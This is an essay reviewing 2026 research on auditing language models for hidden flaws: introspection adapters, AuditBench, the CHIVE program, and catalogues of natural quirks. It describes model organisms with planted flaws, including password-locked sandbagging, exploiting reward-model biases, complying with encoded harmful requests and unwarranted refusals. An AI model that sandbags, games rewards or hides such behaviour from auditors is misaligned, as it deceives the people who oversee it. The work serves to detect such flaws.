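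Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, did this with a small set of extra weights that a developer attaches to a model. With the adapter attached, the model describes its own planted flaw when someone asks a general question, such as whether it has any unusual characteristics. They built the adapter in four steps:

1. They fine-tuned hundreds of copies of one base model, each with a known behaviour. The full collection has 682 copies in eight categories.
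2. They wrote first-person descriptions of each behaviour, for the copy to give as its answers.
3. They attached the same adapter to all the copies in turn and trained only the adapter, until each copy answered with its own description.
4. They trained the adapter further on copies they had kept back, rewarding accurate descriptions over invented ones.

The categories vary widely. Some copies mention tidal pools whatever the subject, some introduce mistakes only when asked to correct spelling, and some always choose the cheapest home. Others downplay fire risks, and others answer maths questions correctly only if the user gives a password. One category is harmless and includes a medical expert who stresses safety. A developer can attach the finished adapter to any new model fine-tuned from the same base.

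### Large gains nearby, small gains further away

Shenoy and colleagues trained adapters for Qwen3-14B on one, three, five or seven categories of planted flaws, then measured how often the adapters' answers named the right flaw. On new flaws from the same collection, the rate rose from 20.5% with one category to 64.4% with seven. On AuditBench, whose flaws and training methods differ from those in the collection, the rate rose from 1.9% with one category to 10.0% with five, then levelled off.

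So the wider set brought a gain of 44 percentage points on flaws close to the list and 8 points on flaws further from it. Part of the larger gain may simply reflect familiarity with the tested categories. If the new flaws came from every category in the collection, an adapter trained on one category was tested mostly on unfamiliar kinds, while an adapter trained on seven was tested on familiar ones.

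Adding categories also adds models, so the gain could have come from the extra models alone, but another experiment suggests it did not. Using a larger base model, Shenoy and colleagues kept all eight categories but only 40% of the behaviours in each. The adapter then did slightly worse on the familiar categories and no worse on AuditBench. A red team that wants to help tool-builders should therefore add new kinds of flaw before more variants of old ones.

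Adding a category can also make an adapter worse. Among adapters trained on seven of the eight categories, those trained on the harmless category identified AuditBench flaws in 25.6% of answers on average, compared with 40.5% for the combination without it. Shenoy and colleagues suspect that a hundred models with the same harmless behaviour taught the adapter not to report harm. Some of the difference may be chance, since results vary between training runs.

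The low AuditBench scores come from the smaller model. The main adapter uses Llama 3.3 70B, which is about five times larger and which AuditBench also uses. An AI auditor using that adapter found the flaw in 59% of runs, compared with 53% for the next best tool in the comparison.

The 59% and the 10.0% also measure different things. The 10.0% is the share of single answers that name the flaw, while the 59% is the share of investigations in which the auditor included the flaw among ten guesses. If each answer had an independent one in ten chance of naming the flaw, an auditor who asked twenty questions would have an 88% chance of hearing it at least once. The larger adapter's answers named the flaw at least once for 50 of the 56 AuditBench models.

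The adapter also helped reveal some flaws quite unlike those in its training set. Nine models had learned to answer encoded harmful requests, and a program that summarised the adapter's answers identified the failure to refuse 57.8% of the time, although the adapter never mentioned the codes. On a model trained to exploit dozens of biases in its reward system, the adapter revealed 16 of 52 biases, compared with two without it, but did not reveal the aim that connected them.

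All of these flaws were added after the adapter was trained, but an auditor may face a model whose base is already flawed. To imitate that case, Shenoy and colleagues trained a new adapter on each of two AuditBench models. With these adapters, 8% and 10% of answers named the original flaw, compared with 22% and 26% when the flaw was added after the adapter's training. Without an adapter, none of either model's answers named it.

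### Reporting the list instead of the flaw

When Shenoy and colleagues attached the adapter to models that had none of the flaws in its training set, it still tended to report flaws from that set. The problem was especially bad on the original model, which had no planted flaws.

Oak and Cedar are the two sandbagging models from the UK AI Security Institute's auditing game. When applied to them, an adapter whose training set included sandbagging reported some form of it in 33.0% of answers, about twice the 15.8% rate on AuditBench models that do not sandbag. That is a useful signal, since the human auditors had done badly in that game. But the adapter mostly described password-protected failures on particular subjects, such as current events, because its training examples had that form. The comparison also lacked an unflawed model of the same size, so some incidental feature of the two models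 may have caused the higher rate.

In *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026) independently tested the method on eight fine-tuned versions of Qwen3-14B, seven of them with a hidden behaviour, and found a more severe form of the same problem. The share of the adapter's answers that named the right behaviour ranged from none to all, depending on the model. Where the adapter almost never named the right behaviour, more than 95% of its answers described a behaviour the model did not have.

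This means the auditing tool is again limited by what designers imagined. When a model has a flaw that nobody listed, the adapter may describe the most similar listed flaw instead. For example, it might report that a model obsessed with goblins is obsessed with tidal pools. A careful auditor could still treat a wrong description of the right general kind as a reason to look further. But if the adapter confidently reports flaws in every model, including sound ones, the auditor can't tell which reports to follow up.

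Kutsyk and Zieliński offer a way to avoid the list. They train a separate adapter for each suspect model, using that model's fine-tuning data to find the pattern of internal activity the data produces. They then keep that pattern active while the model answers questions about itself. This detected all seven behaviours and roughly halved the rate of false reports. In one case, the model reported broad misbehaviour that a reader of the data would not have expected. The method needs the fine-tuning data, which a developer has but an outside auditor may not. The tests also used small, specialised datasets, whereas a commercial model's training data would be far more mixed.

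### Is it the new kinds that help?

A larger training set can improve an adapter without containing any new kind of flaw. Boëlle, Dixon and Ramé (2026), in *WaXup*, noticed that an ordinary adapter quickly memorised the models it trained on, so they made extra training models by averaging the weights of two existing ones. Such a blend tends to have some of both models' behaviours. When blends made up three quarters of the training examples, the adapter named AuditBench flaws 4.7 percentage points more often.

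This gain didn't require anyone to imagine new kinds of flaws, because blending a model that mentions tidal pools with one that downplays fire risks only combines flaws already on the list. To show that new kinds matter in themselves, an experimenter would have to compare adding a new category with adding an equal number of blends from the old categories.

Another option is to train on flaws that nobody planted. Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues (2026), in *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning*, collected 213 fine-tuned models published for all sorts of purposes. They gave the models 1,523 harmful requests, measured whether fine-tuning had made each model more or less likely to comply, and trained adapters to report these changes. The adapters also worked, to some extent, on models and categories of harm outside their training data.

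This is the most direct evidence here that experience with some unplanned side effects can help a tool recognise others, but the range of side effects is narrow. People had chosen 13 categories of harm in advance, and every measurement concerned compliance with harmful requests, so an unrelated side effect, such as an unexpected fondness for goblins, would have been missed.

### Tools that failed on natural behaviours

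Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, tested auditing tools on a much wider variety of natural behaviours. Their program, CHIVE, finds odd behaviour in an ordinary model and looks for its cause:

1. *Sample.* The program gives the model thousands of prompts, most of them from real conversations, and collects 30 responses to each.
2. *Screen.* A language model, usually Claude Opus 4.6, reads the responses and flags unexpected behaviour.
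3. *Investigate.* An AI agent edits the prompt in 5 to 15 ways and collects new responses each time, to see which edits make the behaviour more or less common.
4. *Verify.* A judge checks how well the experiments support the agent's explanation.

In one case, Google's Gemma 3 27B misstated the range of a short random-number function in 26 of 30 responses. The function's two inputs were named "max" and "min", which was misleading because the function could return numbers above "max". When the agent renamed them "a" and "b", only one response in 30 contained the error. Nobody had planted this mistake or known its cause, but the experiment provides a reliable label for it, which is that renaming the inputs removes the error in nearly all responses.

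Karvonen and colleagues built a test from such labels. A second AI agent, the predictor, reads a conversation and a proposed edit, then estimates the chance that the edit would change how often the behaviour occurs by at least 30 percentage points. Some predictors could also use one of three tools that read the model's internal activity. An *activation oracle* is a model that answers questions about that activity, a *natural-language autoencoder* describes it in words, and a *sparse autoencoder* breaks it down into labelled features.

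All three types of tool had helped auditors find planted flaws, but none improved the predictions. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the tools changed the score for Gemma by between −0.012 and +0.004, depending on how many times the predictor could use them and how much they returned. None of these changes was distinguishable from zero. The result was the same for a second target model, and for Gemma with predictors from OpenAI and Google.

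The likely explanation is that a planted flaw is visible when it appears out of context. If a model has a secret fixation, a tool may show the concept active in a conversation that never mentions it, and the auditor sees at once that it doesn't belong. In the random-number case, the cause was two words already in the prompt. The tools usually detected both the relevant feature of the prompt and the resulting behaviour but seldom connected them. The natural-language autoencoder's output included the connection for only 0.6% of the edits that made a difference.

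### Why the comparison is not clean

Auditing games and the CHIVE test differ in more than whether the flaws were planted. In an auditing game, the auditor has to find out what the behaviour is, while in the CHIVE test, the predictor already knows the behaviour and has to judge what causes it. A tool could be good at finding a behaviour and useless for explaining it, whether or not the behaviour was planted, so these results don't show that tools developed on planted flaws fail on natural ones.

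The results so far fill only two of four possible combinations:

| | Find an unknown behaviour | Predict whether an edit changes a known behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Planted flaws | Tools helped | No result |
| Natural behaviours | No result | Tools did not help |

A result in either empty cell would help separate the effect of the flaws from the effect of the task. AuditBench already includes a suitable flaw, Contextual Optimism. An experimenter could ask whether removing the mention of Anthropic from a researcher's prompt would make the model's feedback less positive. If the tools didn't help answer that question either, the type of question would be the more likely reason they failed in CHIVE.

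The selection of behaviours matters too. CHIVE keeps only behaviours that appear in at least 30% of responses, and the final test favours those with a clear cause that a prompt edit can reveal. Many such causes may be easy to guess without a tool. Karvonen and colleagues described four behaviours to two older Claude models without giving the causes. Three of the researchers had helped to explain these behaviours in an earlier paper on the natural-language autoencoder. Each model's first three guesses included the published cause in at least 60% of attempts.

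In one of these cases, a model answered an English prompt in Russian because its training data paired translated prompts with untranslated answers. It would be sensible to check for the same cause in DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which gave the unexplained Russian reply about the lifeboat. If causes are often this easy to guess, noticing the behaviour is the harder part of an audit, and the CHIVE test leaves that part out.

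CHIVE also produced some evidence that variety helps. Karvonen and colleagues used its experiments to train two models to predict how edits would change their own behaviour. Both models also got better at judging whether a hint in the prompt had changed their answer, a task that was not in the training. Earlier work had tried the reverse, going from hints to more general questions, with little success. One method gained 35 percentage points on hints but only 2 on ordinary benchmark questions. Varied natural examples therefore seem to prepare a model for a narrow artificial task better than the reverse. However, the trained models did about as well as Claude Opus 4.8, which only read the conversations, so they may have learned general patterns rather than anything private about themselves.

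### The same flaw can be easy or hard to read

Even a clean comparison between planted and natural flaws would not isolate the effect of designers' imagination, because models also acquire the two kinds in different ways. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) measured how much this matters by planting each of three harmless flaws in several ways. The flaws were false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, and a habit of mentioning submarines whenever the subject is military.

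The researchers trained 61 small models, using seven methods. Some methods further trained a finished model on conversations, documents or pairs of better and worse answers. The most realistic method, *integrated* training, altered part of the model's original training data, so the model learned the flaw along with everything else. The researchers also made 96 *students*, models of a different type that learned the flaw from another model's responses.

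A flaw that shows more often is easier to find, so Szablewski and colleagues adjusted the training until models with the same flaw displayed it about equally often. For most of the models they trained directly, the rates were within six percentage points of the integrated version. They then gave an AI investigator the answers of an activation oracle and recorded how often it identified the flaw:

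| How the model acquired the flaw | Flaw correctly identified |
|---|---|
| All direct training methods | 41.1% |
| Integrated training only | 10.8% |
| All students | 16.3% |
| Students of models trained on example conversations | 28.9% |
| Students of models trained on documents | 21.7% |
| Students of models trained on pairs of answers | 5.6% |

The flaws are the same in every row, so the differences can't come from how imaginatively they were chosen. Suppose an auditing tool finds 41% of planted flaws but only 11% of natural ones. That gap can arise from the training method alone, so it wouldn't show that the red team had chosen the wrong kinds of flaws. It would be fairer to compare natural flaws with flaws that a red team had planted by integrated training.

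There is no simple rule for making a planted flaw realistic. The ranking of methods by how hard they made the flaw to read changed with the flaw, the tool and the type of model, although integrated training usually ranked near the hard end. Mixing in unrelated training data, a common recommendation, made the flaw harder for the activation oracle to read in two of eight comparisons, easier in two and about the same in four. Reshuffling the data made little difference, so the gaps between methods are unlikely to be due to chance.

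These experiments used harmless flaws in models with about a billion parameters, so the exact percentages may not hold for larger models. They also concern tools that read a model's internal activity. The training method may matter less to auditors who only talk to a model, since the researchers deliberately made the flaws equally visible in the models' responses.

Careless training can also damage a model in ways that affect the audit. *How to Train Your Model Organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) re-examined 19 of these models and found two that showed the cake flaw equally often, although one of them repeated itself endlessly in ordinary conversation. One tool, which translates internal activity into likely words, revealed more about the flaw in models that had kept more of their general knowledge (a correlation of 0.76). So a carelessly planted flaw is not always easier to find. In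 a separate set of models with medical biases, the direction of this correlation varied by bias, and none of these correlations proves that the damage caused the difference.

### Catalogues of flaws that nobody planted

Test builders could use flaws that researchers have found in ordinary models, so that the test doesn't depend on the designers' choice of flaws or training method. CHIVE and two other projects supply some of these flaws.

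SURF, a search program that Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) describe in *Chunky Post-Training*, looks for behaviour that would be good in a different situation. Asked whether 5 + 8 = 13, Claude Haiku 4.5 said no and gave the correct answer as 5 + 8 = 13. Claude Opus 4.5 treated a parent's message about a child locked in a room as an amusing riddle. SURF generates 360 prompts per round from short descriptions of prompt features, has a judge score the responses, and favours the features of the highest-scoring prompts.

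Because Tülu 3's training data is public, the researchers could trace some of these faults in the model to their source. Tülu 3 sometimes denies that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod. Its training data contains about 250 examples that correctly reject false claims about inventions, and the model had learned to reject true claims in the same format. When Murray and colleagues trained new models with fewer of these examples, or with more examples that confirmed true claims, the fault became less common.

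This fault is very well suited to a planted-flaw test. It arose by accident, so we know ordinary training can produce such a flaw. Its cause is also known, and a tester can train matching models with and without it.

WeirdChat, Chowdhury and colleagues' collection of more than 175,000 transcripts, is broader. One of its prompts, a question about cleaning grout, has led a model called Inkling to make a sexual advance. Some behaviours appear in almost every response to a given prompt and others in about 1%, so a tester could choose how rare a flaw should be. All of them appear in response to a single message, so the collection leaves out faults that develop over a long conversation.

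Neither catalogue can serve as an answer key without changes. With 1,300 patterns spread over six models, an auditor given ten guesses, as in AuditBench, would probably match at least one, so auditors would have to be scored on the share of known patterns they find. The catalogues are also public, so later auditors may have trained on them.

### Who decides what is unexpected?

The catalogues also depend on somebody's idea of a flaw, which enters each search at a different point. SURF needs a written description of the failure before it starts. Murray and colleagues searched for five failures, including unnecessary code, unwarranted refusals and wrongly contradicting the user. WeirdChat's searches also targeted behaviours that people had described. A language model then ranked the results by how surprising or dangerous they were, which affects what a reader sees first but doesn't remove any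 results.

CHIVE needs no named behaviour, which makes it the most open of the three, but a screening model limits what it includes. The model rates each set of responses from 1 to 5 for unexpectedness, and the program drops any set rated below 3. With written instructions alone, the model chose dull behaviours that were too similar, so Karvonen and colleagues reviewed its choices by hand over many rounds and built a pool of 185 examples, five of which accompany each request. The ratings therefore partly reflect the researchers' own judgement of what is unexpected.

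This still restricts the results much less than a list of flaws would. The screener could flag a wrong answer about a random-number function without anyone first thinking of a misleading input name. It only had to recognise the error, so the restriction is a form of the scoring limit. The more worrying omissions are behaviours that look normal in any one set of responses. The screener might well have missed OpenAI's goblins, because an occasional creature metaphor is not odd and would rarely appear in 30% of responses to the same prompt.

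The catalogue probably also misses habits that the screener shares with the target. In one run, Qwen3.5 screened and investigated its own responses. If it has a mannerism that it also rates as ordinary, the catalogue will never include it. A Claude auditor tested on behaviours that another Claude model had selected would have a milder form of this advantage, because the test would tend to leave out behaviours that both models consider ordinary.

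Researchers could estimate how much a screener misses by having people read a random sample of what it rejects. If it rejects the responses to 3,000 prompts, and readers find something odd in 4 of a random 100, it has missed oddities in about 120. Readers from several professions, or screeners from several model families, would catch more oddities. To catch something like the goblins, they would also need to see responses to many different prompts side by side and compare counts of unusual words with those from an earlier model.
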